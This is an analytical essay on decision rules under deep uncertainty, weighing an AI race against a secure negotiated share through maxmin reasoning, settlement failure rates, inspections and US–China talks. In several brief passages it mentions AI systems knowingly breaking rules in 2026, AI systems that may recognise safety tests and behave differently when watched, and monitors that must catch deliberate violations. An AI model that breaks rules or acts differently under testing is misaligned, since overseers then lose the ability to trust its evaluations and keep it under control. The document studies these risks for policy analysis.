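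In the model of Crès and colleagues, each adviser can also be uncertain and have a set of priors rather than one. The decision maker does not need to see these sets. She can ask each adviser for the lowest expected utility of the race over their set, then take the lowest weighted average of the answers across the weights she permits. They prove that this gives the same rating as combining all the underlying priors. If nine advisers rate the race at 0.6 and one rates it at 0.2, a share worth 0.5 wins if the government's permitted weights include one that gives the dissenter more than a quarter of the total.

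Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, gives a reason to use weights. He considers rules under which the decision maker's rating of an act depends only on the experts' ratings of that act, and shows that only rules using a set of weights ensure that she follows the experts whenever they all prefer the same option. But this unanimity requirement does not fix how large the set should be, and its size determines whether one expert has a veto.

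Keeping only the priors that every adviser accepts can leave the government more certain than any of them. If one adviser puts the chance of winning between 30 and 70 per cent and another puts it between 70 and 95, the only estimate they share is 70, and the government would act as if it knew the odds exactly. Crès and colleagues reject this method using a similar example, in which two uncertain experts leave the decision maker with no uncertainty. They say her confidence comes from "an optimistic mix of the pessimistic views of the experts".

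Another response to the veto is to rank one act above another only if it does better under both the worst prior and the best one, as Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024) propose in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*. In the running example, the share is worth 0.5 under every prior, while the race is worth 0.308 under its worst prior and 0.832 under its best. The chooser therefore cannot rank them, and the pessimistic prior no longer decides. Bewley's unanimity rule also fails to rank them. The new rule ranks more acts than Bewley's in general, but the two always agree when one option is a constant act, so the new rule is no more help than Bewley's to a government choosing between a race and a secure share.

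Bardier and colleagues also study how to complete such rankings by taking a weighted average of the worst and best values. The share then wins if the worst value has a weight above about 63 per cent. A government would have to be clearly more cautious than hopeful to choose the share, and the worst value alone would no longer decide the choice.

### Rules for admitting priors

Gajdos and colleagues take the chooser's information as given, but a government has to decide what counts as information and can choose from several rules for doing so.

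One source for the set of priors is disagreement among experts, which Ilut lists in *Ambiguity in Macro* as an observable proxy for ambiguity. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) examines the conditions under which a society's prior set contains only weighted averages of its members' priors, so that the society adds no ambiguity beyond their disagreement. If every adviser puts the risk of losing control between 1 and 30 per cent, a government that uses only such averages cannot consider a risk of 50 per cent. This excludes scenarios that no adviser believes, but it would also leave the government exposed to any mistake that all its advisers share, which is a real danger if they read the same classified reports.

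The result also depends on who counts as an adviser. Suppose two rival governments each put their own chance of victory at 90 per cent. Each estimate implies that the other government's chance is at most 10 per cent. A government that regards its rival's analysts as competent has some reason to admit their estimate, since they may know things about their own programme that nobody else does. The share would then beat the race in every row of the earlier table except the last, where the two could tie, but only if control were certain. To exclude the estimate, the government needs evidence that the rival is mistaken, beyond the fact that it is a rival.

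A stricter test is statistical plausibility, which admits every probability that the data do not reject. If a country had won nine of ten comparable technological contests, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its chance of winning would run from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. With a break-even probability of 80 per cent, it would take the share. If it had won 90 of 100, the interval would start at about 82 per cent and it would race. But a more cautious 99 per cent interval would start just under 80 per cent, and the country would take the share. Its decision would then depend on the choice of confidence level, which has nothing to do with AI.

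In practice, there are fewer than ten comparable contests. Earlier races for nuclear weapons or space travel differed from this one in important ways, and analysts disagree about which races are relevant. A test of statistical plausibility would therefore allow a very wide range of probabilities of winning. That helps the argument for the share, although a government could reasonably object that the test excludes almost nothing and so isn't very useful.

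A decision-maker might instead start with a list of models and remove those that events refute. The rule-breaking incidents of 2026 count strongly against any model in which AI systems obey every rule they understand. Removing such models raises the lowest risk of losing control among the remaining models, but it does not change the race's rating, which depends on the highest risk. That rating would improve only if evidence refuted the pessimistic models. This is harder because they mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so a model that predicts a catastrophe from future superintelligence can fit everything that has happened so far.

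According to Ilut and Schneider, in models of learning under ambiguity, the set of priors can shrink as data accumulate and expand when the news is itself ambiguous. A good result on a safety test is ambiguous if the AI system may have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

Even when evidence shrinks the set, it may not favour the share. Ilut and Schneider give an example in which climate models disagree about whether the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, with an average probability of one third. If research later brings every model to one third, a Bayesian's estimate stays the same, but a maxmin chooser becomes less cautious because her set has shrunk to a single prior. Similarly, suppose a maxmin government's best estimate of its chance of winning is 90 per cent throughout, and the break-even probability is 80 per cent. If its advisers disagreed enough that it was willing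 to accept the share, and inspections then convinced all of them that the chance was 90 per cent, it would race. Inspections that help to verify an agreement could therefore weaken one side's reason for signing it.

All of these rules still require some judgment. Gilboa and colleagues concede that "intersubjective" would be a more precise word for their "objectively rational" preferences, because these depend on what other people accept. Two governments may accept different facts and so admit different priors. Under the maxmin rule, both will prefer an agreement only if each government's set contains a prior that makes the race worse than its share.

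### Conditions on the set

For a secure share, any one of these conditions is enough:

- An admitted prior puts the chance of winning below the break-even probability, in a race that ends in either dominance or ruin.
- The lowest admitted chance of winning is so low that the race would be worth less than the share even if the AI were certain to stay under control.
- The highest admitted risk of losing control is so high that even certain victory in the remaining cases would not make up for it.
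- The government contaminates its best estimate with arbitrary priors by more than 1 minus the ratio of the break-even probability to that estimate, again in a race with two endings.

Any one of these defeats the argument:

- The evidence excludes every prior that values the race below the share, even if it leaves a wide range of more favourable ones.
- The government accepts a wide range of priors as possible but gives so much weight to a centre that favours racing that its selected set contains no prior favouring the share.
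- All the priors that favour the share come from dissenting advisers, and the government caps their weight too low for them to reverse the choice.
- A low chance of winning and a high risk of losing control are each possible but never occur together, and neither is bad enough alone to bring the race below the share.

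## What it takes for the share to be guaranteed

So far, the share has had the same value under every prior because the chooser was sure to receive it. In practice, the chooser would receive it only if a rival kept its side of the bargain or were unable to break it, and the chooser may be as unsure about that as about the race.

### Settling with a rival or stopping alone

A settlement commits both sides to give up the race, while unilateral restraint commits only the side that stops. The maxmin argument supports accepting an enforced settlement but not stopping alone, which also has a terrible worst case. In Drexler's payoff table in *Coercive Cooperation*, a country that cooperates while its rival seeks domination gets −100, the same as a country that races and loses.

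On those numbers, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival cooperates, racing yields 100 instead of 95. If the rival races, cooperating brings certain defeat, while racing leaves some chance of winning. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better under every prior about the rival's intentions, so a maxmin chooser races just as a Bayesian would. Drexler writes that informed, rational states with mutual confidence would cooperate. But a government that was merely confident of its rival's cooperation could still gain five points by racing. An enforced settlement removes that temptation by ruling out the cases in which only one side cooperates.

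The running example gives a similar result. Dominance is worth 1, the share 0.5, conquest 0.2 and loss of control 0, and racing is worth 0.308 under its worst prior. If the government stops and its rival carries on, the outcome is conquest or loss of control, so restraint is worth at most 0.2, and only 0.14 if the rival has a 30 per cent chance of losing control. A government that cannot rule out that its rival will carry on should race rather than stop alone. It might decide differently if it feared loss of control far more than conquest, as the states in Roussel and colleagues' Safe Harmony world do. Those states pause even while a rival races.

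People who favour racing can reply that no enforced settlement is available. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If he is right, governments and companies today can choose only between racing and stopping alone, and the maxmin rule may well favour racing.

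A government can still use the argument to decide what to accept if a settlement becomes available, and how much to concede to get one. In the running example, any secure share worth more than 0.308 is better than racing. A government that hoped for 0.5 could therefore concede more than a third of that value and still do better than it would by racing.

Drexler thinks officials don't consider settlements partly because they assume that mutual security is technically impossible. Since neither side will accept subordination, racing then looks like the only realistic option. He suggests that a government that sees a better option should press its rival to accept it, using what Thomas Schelling called warnings instead of threats. A warning describes what will follow anyway, such as the danger of an uncontrolled arms race, rather than promising punishment. But a military build-up meant as pressure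 looks much like a bid for dominance. Drexler observes that, under deep uncertainty, seeking peace through strength becomes indistinguishable in practice from seeking offensive superiority.

### How often the settlement may fail

A settlement can beat the race even if it might fail. Suppose it fails with probability f, and failure means conquest by a rival that cheated. The share is then worth 0.5 × (1 − f) + 0.2 × f, which exceeds 0.308 as long as f is below 64 per cent. If failure means catastrophe, perhaps because a hurried secret project escapes control, the second term is zero and the limit is about 38 per cent. Both limits depend heavily on the size of the share.

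| Value of the share if the settlement holds | Highest tolerable chance of failure, if failure means conquest | Highest tolerable chance of failure, if failure means catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 56% |

These limits look generous because the race is so bad under its worst prior. If the government could rule out a chance of winning below 50 per cent, the race would rate 0.42, and the limits for a share worth 0.5 would drop to 27 and 16 per cent. All these limits apply to the highest chance of failure that the government cannot rule out. A minister whose best guess is that the rival has a 10 per cent chance of cheating successfully should still race if she cannot rule out a 70 per cent chance.

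A settlement also has to last, and the requirement is much more demanding when stated as a yearly risk. Over fifty years, a 64 per cent chance of failure corresponds to about 2 per cent a year, and a 38 per cent chance to about 1 per cent a year. These yearly limits are somewhat too strict, because they treat a collapse in the last year as no better than one in the first.

If the settlement collapses openly and both sides resume the race with the same odds as before, the government is no worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it accepts the share however likely such a collapse is. The danger is a breach that the government discovers too late. A settlement that often collapses openly could therefore be better than one that rarely fails but does so without warning.

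With the vacuous set of priors, the share loses its advantage if a catastrophic failure is possible at all. But if the worst possible failure is conquest, the share rates 0.2 and still beats the race.

### Hedging between a race and an insecure share

Once the settlement can fail, each option has a worst prior, and the two priors may differ. The government might judge the race by a prior on which its rival's researchers are excellent, and the settlement by a different prior on which the rival is good at hiding laboratories.

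When the worst priors differ, a mixture of the options can rate higher than either. Suppose the government cannot choose between two priors:

| Option | Rival is strong but easy to monitor | Rival is weak but good at hiding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.308 | 0.832 | 0.308 |
| Insecure share | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 0.404 | 0.546 | 0.404 |

The share is worth 0.26 under the second prior because the settlement has an 80 per cent chance of ending in conquest. The coin toss does better than either option because each option does well under the prior where the other does badly. The best mixture chooses the race about 31 per cent of the time and has a worst-case value of 0.44.

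A share worth 0.5 under both priors offers no such benefit, because a constant act cannot hedge. An insecure share that did worst under the same prior as the race would not help either, because hedging requires the two options to do worst under different priors.

Governments are unlikely to toss a coin, but they might accept a settlement and keep a research programme in reserve. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, a December 2024 essay, recommends something comparable, with governments continuing to compete in the near term while preparing plans for a late switch to joint security. Unlike a coin toss, this combines the two approaches, so it is a separate option with its own risks. The most obvious is that a rival would struggle to tell a reserve programme from preparations to cheat, so the programme could bring down the settlement it was meant to insure.

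### Inspections that protect secrets

Verification would help deter cheating and reveal failures. Governments resist it because inspectors may learn more than whether the government being inspected is keeping its word. To address this, Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) proposes using "structured transparency", a set of controls over what inspectors can find out and what they can do with it.

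Controls can limit the number and kinds of questions that inspectors may ask. Time windows can delay the release of information until it has lost its military value. AI systems inside a sealed environment can search sensitive records and report only specific signs of a threat. For an AI settlement, such a system might examine a data centre's records and report only whether anyone had trained a model above an agreed size. Encryption can require several parties' consent for access, so that no single official can unlock everything.

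Hostile states have accepted arrangements of this sort before, when both gained from revealing selected facts to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites and production facilities, with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could see. They also left their missile silos visible to each other's satellites.

AI may be harder to monitor than missiles. Missile silos are large and hard to move, but a new algorithm can fit on a small drive. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs, so inspectors who counted chips could miss a breach. Drexler acknowledges that larger monitoring systems are more complex, have more ways to fail and offer attackers more openings. The two sides would also have to trust the monitoring system, although he thinks they could build that trust gradually by letting each other inspect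 its design and operation.

### Defences, sabotage and resilience

If a rival could not win by cheating, verification would matter less. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that arming for defence alarms other countries most when they can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attackers have the advantage. Drexler thinks AI could improve both conditions. Countries would use AI to design and build defensive systems in enormous numbers, and verification would confirm that the systems could only defend. He calls the result defensive stability. The defensive weapons would not need to be better than offensive ones, because a country could deploy far more of them.

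Abundance alone would not guarantee a country's share. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that the prospect of abundance gives countries a motive to cooperate but doesn't make them secure. A rival's wealth does no harm unless the rival uses it to attack, so a country can safely accept a smaller share only if it has assurance that the rival won't.

The timing is a problem for the maxmin argument, because countries could build these defences only once AI had greatly expanded what they could design and manufacture, and by then they would have run much of the race. Drexler expects the switch to come "late in the game, but before a crisis", and thinks it might take years or only months. A government choosing today would therefore choose between the race and a plan to settle later, and the plan would still expose it to most of the dangers of racing in the meantime.

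The defences would also depend on AI that stays under control. Drexler argues that people can get reliable results from unreliable systems by giving each one a narrow task and having others compete with, criticise and monitor it. He does not assume that each system behaves well, so the incidents of 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules don't refute his argument. But because of those incidents, the monitors would have to catch deliberate violations as well as mistakes.

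Sabotage is another possible way to enforce a guaranteed share. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which rivals would disable any project that bid for dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that such threats would be credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Governments would also have no clear threshold for striking, so each side would watch the other nervously and might attack by mistake, which could start the war that enforcement was supposed to prevent.

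Mazarr would rely on mutual promises of restraint, good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. A country can build resilience without its rival's consent, by hardening its infrastructure and dispersing its AI facilities. If that raised the value of conquest from 0.2 to 0.3, the race would rate 0.357, but a settlement worth 0.5 could fail up to 71 per cent of the time, instead of 64, before the race became the better choice. Resilience also helps the loser of a race, though not by as much. But Mazarr's measures include hiding facilities, which would make them harder for a treaty's inspectors to find.

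He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. If so, a government would have time to notice a breach and respond. The settlement would be much less secure if progress came in a sudden leap.

### A claim on the winner's income

Companies could promise to share the proceeds without agreeing to stop. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers commit in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams trade safety for speed. A firm that has pledged most of its winnings has less to gain from coming first, so it sacrifices less safety.

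In the paper's main example, two firms each regard the other's victory as half as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the paper's formulas give a 23 per cent chance of disaster. If both firms pledge everything, neither has a reason to sacrifice safety and the chance falls to zero. Both are then better off on average, provided that giving the money away scores no more than about 0.4 on a scale of badness where keeping it scores 0 and disaster scores 1.

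Firms may be able to pledge less once they know who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and giving money away scores 0.4 on the same scale. The smallest pledge that makes it choose full safety is

(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.625.

The leader gives up 62.5 per cent of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because it no longer risks losing everything. Bova and colleagues find that firms generally have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

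A windfall clause still falls well short of the guaranteed share. The money goes to good causes, so a losing firm or country benefits only if the clause names it as a recipient or if it cares about those causes. The clause also pays nothing after a catastrophe. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins, so that firms don't wait for others to sign, but this gives each competitor a veto.

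The bigger problem is whether the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues show that firms rarely want to leave the clause mid-race as they learn who is ahead, but not that the winner will honour it afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues had earlier worried that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but that incentive doesn't guarantee they will find one. A claim on income is hardest to enforce against a winner that has achieved dominance, which is when the loser most needs it.

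Suppose that, in the running example, a clause among governments reduced the value of winning from 1 to 0.8, raised the value of losing from 0.2 to 0.4 and removed all risk of losing control. Even with a 30 per cent chance of winning, the race would be worth 0.52, slightly more than the secure share. If the government could not rule out its rival refusing to honour the clause, that value would drop to 0.38. The gain in safety would probably disappear too, because a rival that expected to keep everything would again have reason to cut corners.

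### Detection and trust

In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh analyse what it would take for rivals to stop racing without an outside enforcer. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress by the leading firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and each keeps earning money from what it has built, much as if it had received a share.

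Beyond a certain level of technology, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival does too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race does not continue past that level in any equilibrium. A firm left racing alone past that level would prefer to stop, so its rival can stop first and count on it to follow.

Slow detection makes stopping first less attractive, because the firm that stops loses ground and remains exposed to the risk of disaster while its rival races on. If detection is slow enough, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. In one numerical example, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Since disaster would come after one period of racing on average, even very slow detection prevents endless racing, provided that each firm knows the other is rational.

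The results are much worse if firms doubt this. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. With the same numbers and an average detection lag of two periods, their formulas give three ranges of trust.

| Each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is rational | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Nobody ever stops, and disaster is certain |
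| Between 9% and 17% | Rational firms may stop immediately or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust grows |

If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. The thresholds are this low because racing is close to suicidal in the example, and firms would need to trust each other more if the technology were less dangerous.

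Faster detection does not always make an agreement to stop easier to sustain. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, both can agree to stop at once when the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 periods. With a shorter lag, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 0.6 periods, because a firm can then expect a rational rival to notice soon and follow. A modest improvement in inspections could therefore weaken a fragile settlement. A treaty that required both sides to stop before either could check on the other would have to allow for this.

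The firms in this model know the odds that their rival is rational, and they maximise average profit. Ambiguity about those odds would make them less willing to stop first. Suppose a firm thinks the chance of a rational rival is somewhere between 5 and 60 per cent. The lag is still two periods, and a rational rival stops only once it detects that the other firm has stopped. At the midpoint, stopping first is worth about 1.55 on the model's scale and racing 1.18. At 5 per cent, stopping first is worth only 0.87. A Bayesian firm using the midpoint would therefore stop, but a maxmin firm would keep racing. The same caution that leads a firm to favour a guaranteed share thus makes it harder for rivals to reach one on their own.

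Two of the model's assumptions also matter for a real settlement. In the model, firms that stop can never start again, whereas a government could resume a programme it had suspended. Fudenberg and Koh think the threat of resuming could either encourage earlier restraint or keep a race going. They also assume that the danger ends when both firms stop. If systems already in use continued to pose a risk, a severe but steady danger would give no one a reason to stop, because stopping would not remove it, and the share would again not be secure.

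### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments say the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and announce a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

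According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The two presidents were to take the dialogue further at a meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent also said the countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. In September, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

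These terms don't promise or enforce a share. Talking about benefits gives neither country a claim on the other's income, and the announced measures don't require anyone to slow down or admit inspectors. An incident channel relies on each side to report its own accidents, so it would not reveal a secret programme. It could still keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular contact might slowly build the trust that Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on.

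Better testing would also make the race safer. If the highest risk of losing control that a government could not rule out fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the race's rating would rise from 0.308 to 0.396. If failure meant conquest, a settlement worth 0.5 could then fail at most 35 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent, and still rate at least as high as the race.

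## Whether the worst prior should decide this choice

A government that knows which priors it cannot rule out and how far it can trust a settlement may still ask why the least favourable prior should decide what it does. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms describe someone who chooses this way, but they don't oblige anyone to do so. The case for the maxmin rule starts from the problems with picking a single prior and acting on it.

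### When the evidence is too thin for one prior

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". A passer-by has no idea what the words mean, or whether they belong to chemistry, grammar or algebra. Someone asks her how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. She could answer 50 per cent. But the classes might also be disjoint, or overlap, or all abordites might be cydophines, and if she treats these four possibilities as equally likely, she gets 25 per cent. Any answer would be consistent, but it seems irrational to choose a number arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

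This matters more when a decision depends on the number. In another of their examples, the American administration must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about whether it will have a working weapon within a year. If the best decision at a probability of 90 per cent differs from the best decision at 20 per cent, the administration can hardly defend a war by picking 90 and acting as if it knew that figure was right. The AI race also involves a secretive rival, divided experts and a choice that changes with the estimate.

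On this view, rational beliefs should be consistent with one another and supported by evidence. Someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of Savage's axioms for life, because no evidence will change her mind, but she is still irrational. Where evidence is scarce, the two demands can conflict. The maxmin rule lets people choose without inventing a probability, but it violates Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payment common to two bets should not affect which is better. People usually violate the principle too when betting on Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, because they prefer red to black but switch to black when the same payment for yellow is added to both bets.

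Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler find the principle less compelling when a theorist has had to construct the states, as in the AI race. Each state describes the result of both racing and settling, so a government that settles never learns whether it would have won. Three states and four outcomes also yield 64 conceivable acts, of which the government can perform only two. Savage requires it to rank all 64, and it has some excuse for not ranking the 62 it cannot perform. But the 1989 theorem requires the same ranking, so this objection applies to the maxmin rule too.

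They describe two ways to decide without a justified prior, and consider neither perfectly rational. One is to keep to a default unless there is good reason to leave it, and the other is to look at the worst case. In the war example, they use both to argue for peace. In the AI race the two can conflict, because the default may be to carry on racing, as under Bewley's rule, while looking at the worst case favours a secure share. Thin evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a single prior, but adopting the maxmin rule requires a further argument.

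### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls offered such an argument in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it. He thought they should compare the worst position under each set of principles and choose the set whose worst position was best. This is Wald's rule, which philosophers call maximin. Rawls did not recommend it for uncertain choices in general. He thought it suited choices with three features:

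1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
2. She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum she can secure.
3. The alternatives have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

The AI race partly meets the first condition. The odds of winning are especially uncertain, but a range of 1 to 30 per cent still provides some information about the risk of losing control. Maximin ignores that range, whereas the maxmin rule uses it to limit the set of priors.

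Whether the race meets the second condition depends on the share and on who is choosing. The gain from dominance over the share, divided by the gap between ruin and dominance, is one minus the break-even probability. With the payoffs in Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation*, that is 2.5 per cent, which is surely small enough. With logarithmic utility and a share equal to a tenth of the expanded total, it is 20 per cent. In the running example, dominance is worth twice as much as the share, so the condition fails. It also fails for a ruler who wants power for its own sake. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* similarly questions whether the psychological assumptions behind Rawls's own use of maximin hold for rational people in general.

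Loss of control meets the third condition if anything does, and conquest might too, depending on the conqueror. But the minimum also has to be secure. If a rival could cheat on a settlement and conquer the country, then accepting the share too has an outcome that the government could hardly accept, and Rawls's conditions no longer favour the share.

When the second and third conditions both hold, the break-even probability is close to 1, so a Bayesian government also settles unless it is almost certain of winning. Rawls's conditions thus support the share most clearly when the choice of rule makes little difference.

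The maxmin rule can favour the share even when the second condition fails, as it does in the running example, so the rule needs a separate defence there. When the share is poor, the rule is less cautious than Rawls's maximin. A government using maximin would accept a share worth 0.25, while one using maxmin with the limited prior set would race.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to decide when a society should guard against environmental catastrophe without waiting for reliable odds. A principle that forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe defeats itself, because the precaution might lead to one too. For instance, one could imagine an AI settlement delaying a discovery that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. Gardiner therefore added that the threats considered must be realistic.

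This requirement restricts which outcomes count, much as limits on the prior set restrict which probabilities count, and both require a judgment about what to include. The rule-breaking incidents of 2026 make loss of control harder to dismiss. The conquest of a nuclear power is more doubtful, at least if Fearon is right about deterrence.

Gardiner's principle has critics. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better, and that no single scale ranks such practices from weak to strong. A government might likewise prefer a collection of safeguards to one rule for choosing between a race and a share. An older result shows that certain precise versions of the precautionary principle are inconsistent with other criteria for good decisions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends this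 result to cases of deep uncertainty, where probabilities are unavailable or unreliable. The maxmin rule is at least consistent with its own axioms, and because of the continuity axiom it doesn't put avoiding catastrophe ahead of everything else.

### Ordinary risks and favourable priors

The economist John Harsanyi criticized Rawls's maximin rule in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly, and she could die in a crash. Death is the worst possible outcome, so under maximin she should stay in New York however unlikely a crash is.

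A limited prior set removes the problem. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 1, the New York job 0.5 and death 0. If she can rule out any chance of a crash above one in 100,000, flying is worth at least 0.99999, so the maxmin rule favors it. Harsanyi's objection is decisive against the rule with a vacuous prior set, but the argument for the guaranteed share relies on a limited one.

If the aircraft were an untested design and she could not rule out a 60 per cent chance of a crash, the rule would still keep her at home, but staying there would no longer look foolish. The AI race is closer to this case than to a scheduled flight, because there is no record of earlier attempts to learn the odds from.

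Another complaint is that the rule ignores how good the race looks under favourable priors. In the running example, the race is worth between 0.308 and 0.832. Suppose a second government has the same doubts about control but knows that its chance of winning, if control holds, is exactly 30 per cent. For this government, the race is worth between 0.308 and 0.436. The maxmin rule rates both races at 0.308, even though the first might be far better than the share and the second is worth less than the share under every prior.

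Part of the reply is that the maxmin rule ignores the favourable priors but still counts the favourable outcomes. The worst prior still gives dominance a 21 per cent chance, so if dominance were worth 2 instead of 1, the rule would rate the race at 0.518 and the government would choose it.

That does not justify rating the two races equally. Someone who finds the equal ratings unacceptable can give the best prior some weight, or select a smaller set of priors closer to the centre of her evidence. Either way, she gives up the idea that one unfavourable prior is always enough to decide the choice. A defender of the rule would find it hard to call that a mistake, since the evidence does not determine how cautious she should be.

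### Turning down free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that the usual choices between Ellsberg's bets are errors, and that a theory that treats them as rational will recommend absurd behaviour elsewhere, such as aversion to information.

This could happen to a government that consults a spy. Suppose the government knows its chance of winning is 70 per cent and its break-even probability is 60 per cent, so it plans to race. Before racing, it can hear from an agent in the rival's programme, who is equally likely to bring good or bad news. If the agent is loyal, good news means that victory is certain and bad news means that the chance of winning is 40 per cent. If the agent works for the rival, good news means a 40 per cent chance and bad news means certain victory. The government has no idea how likely the agent is to be loyal.

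Whatever the agent reports, the government cannot rule out that its chance of winning the race is 40 per cent, because good news could come from a disloyal agent and bad news from a loyal one. If it updates every prior in its set, it will therefore take the share after either report. Before the meeting, however, it prefers the race, so it would rather not meet the agent, even though the meeting is free. A Bayesian never has reason to refuse free information in a decision like this.

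Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such a chooser is not averse to information itself. Meeting the agent changes what the government knows, but it also hands the decision to a later government with different preferences. If the government could bind itself now to a plan, such as racing whatever the agent reports, the meeting could do no harm, because the government could always commit to ignoring the report. It might also find a plan that used the report well. So the government weighs the value of information against the value of commitment, and in this case commitment matters more.

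The paper's title refers to three things a theorist might want: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans the chooser will later want to carry out. A theory can fully satisfy any two, but not all three. Siniscalchi gives up the third. Others keep it by letting a chooser's later preferences depend on options she has already passed up and money she has already spent, which produces the sensitivity to sunk costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein also call absurd. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings about that approach. But he denies that a chooser must feel embarrassed by preferences she still holds after careful reflection, and he thinks critics who find them embarrassing are expressing their own tastes.

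This defends the coherence of the maxmin chooser, but it is less reassuring as advice to a cabinet. Ministers who refused to hear an intelligence report because they feared how they would act on it would struggle to justify that to parliament. The objection is weaker if the government must choose once and expects no further evidence. But a real settlement would involve years of inspections and intelligence, so the objection has some force here.

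Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. In daily life, people are sensibly wary of bets with unknown odds, because whoever offers one may have rigged it, and they carry this habit into experiments where nobody has rigged anything. This is a plausible criticism of laboratory behaviour, but the habit makes sense in an AI race, where a rival can hide its progress, exaggerate it or plant false evidence. Even the risk of losing control may involve something like manipulation, if AI systems behave better when they detect a test. But a Bayesian can allow for deception by lowering her estimate, so the value of the habit does not show that the worst prior should decide.

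### What a Bayesian can still reply

A Bayesian government may say that it can always form a best estimate, however shaky, and that refusing to do so only hides the judgment. The maxmin rule also needs numbers, and an arbitrary boundary is no better a basis for a war than an arbitrary prior. A government that cannot justify 55 per cent as its chance of winning may find it no easier to justify 30 per cent as the lowest chance it cannot rule out.

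This is a serious reply to Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, but in the running example the boundary needs less precision than the estimate. With the risk of losing control at its midpoint of 15.5 per cent, a Bayesian races if her chance of winning is above 49 per cent and settles if it is below. That threshold is near the middle of the 30 to 80 per cent range that the evidence allows. A maxmin government that cannot rule out a 30 per cent risk of losing control settles if the lowest chance of winning it considers possible is below 64 per cent, so its analysts could disagree widely about the boundary without changing the decision. If the best estimate of the chance of winning were 90 per cent, with little doubt about it, the Bayesian would have the advantage.

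She can add that diminishing utility often supports settlement anyway, in which case a supporter of the share would probably persuade more people by not mentioning the maxmin rule.

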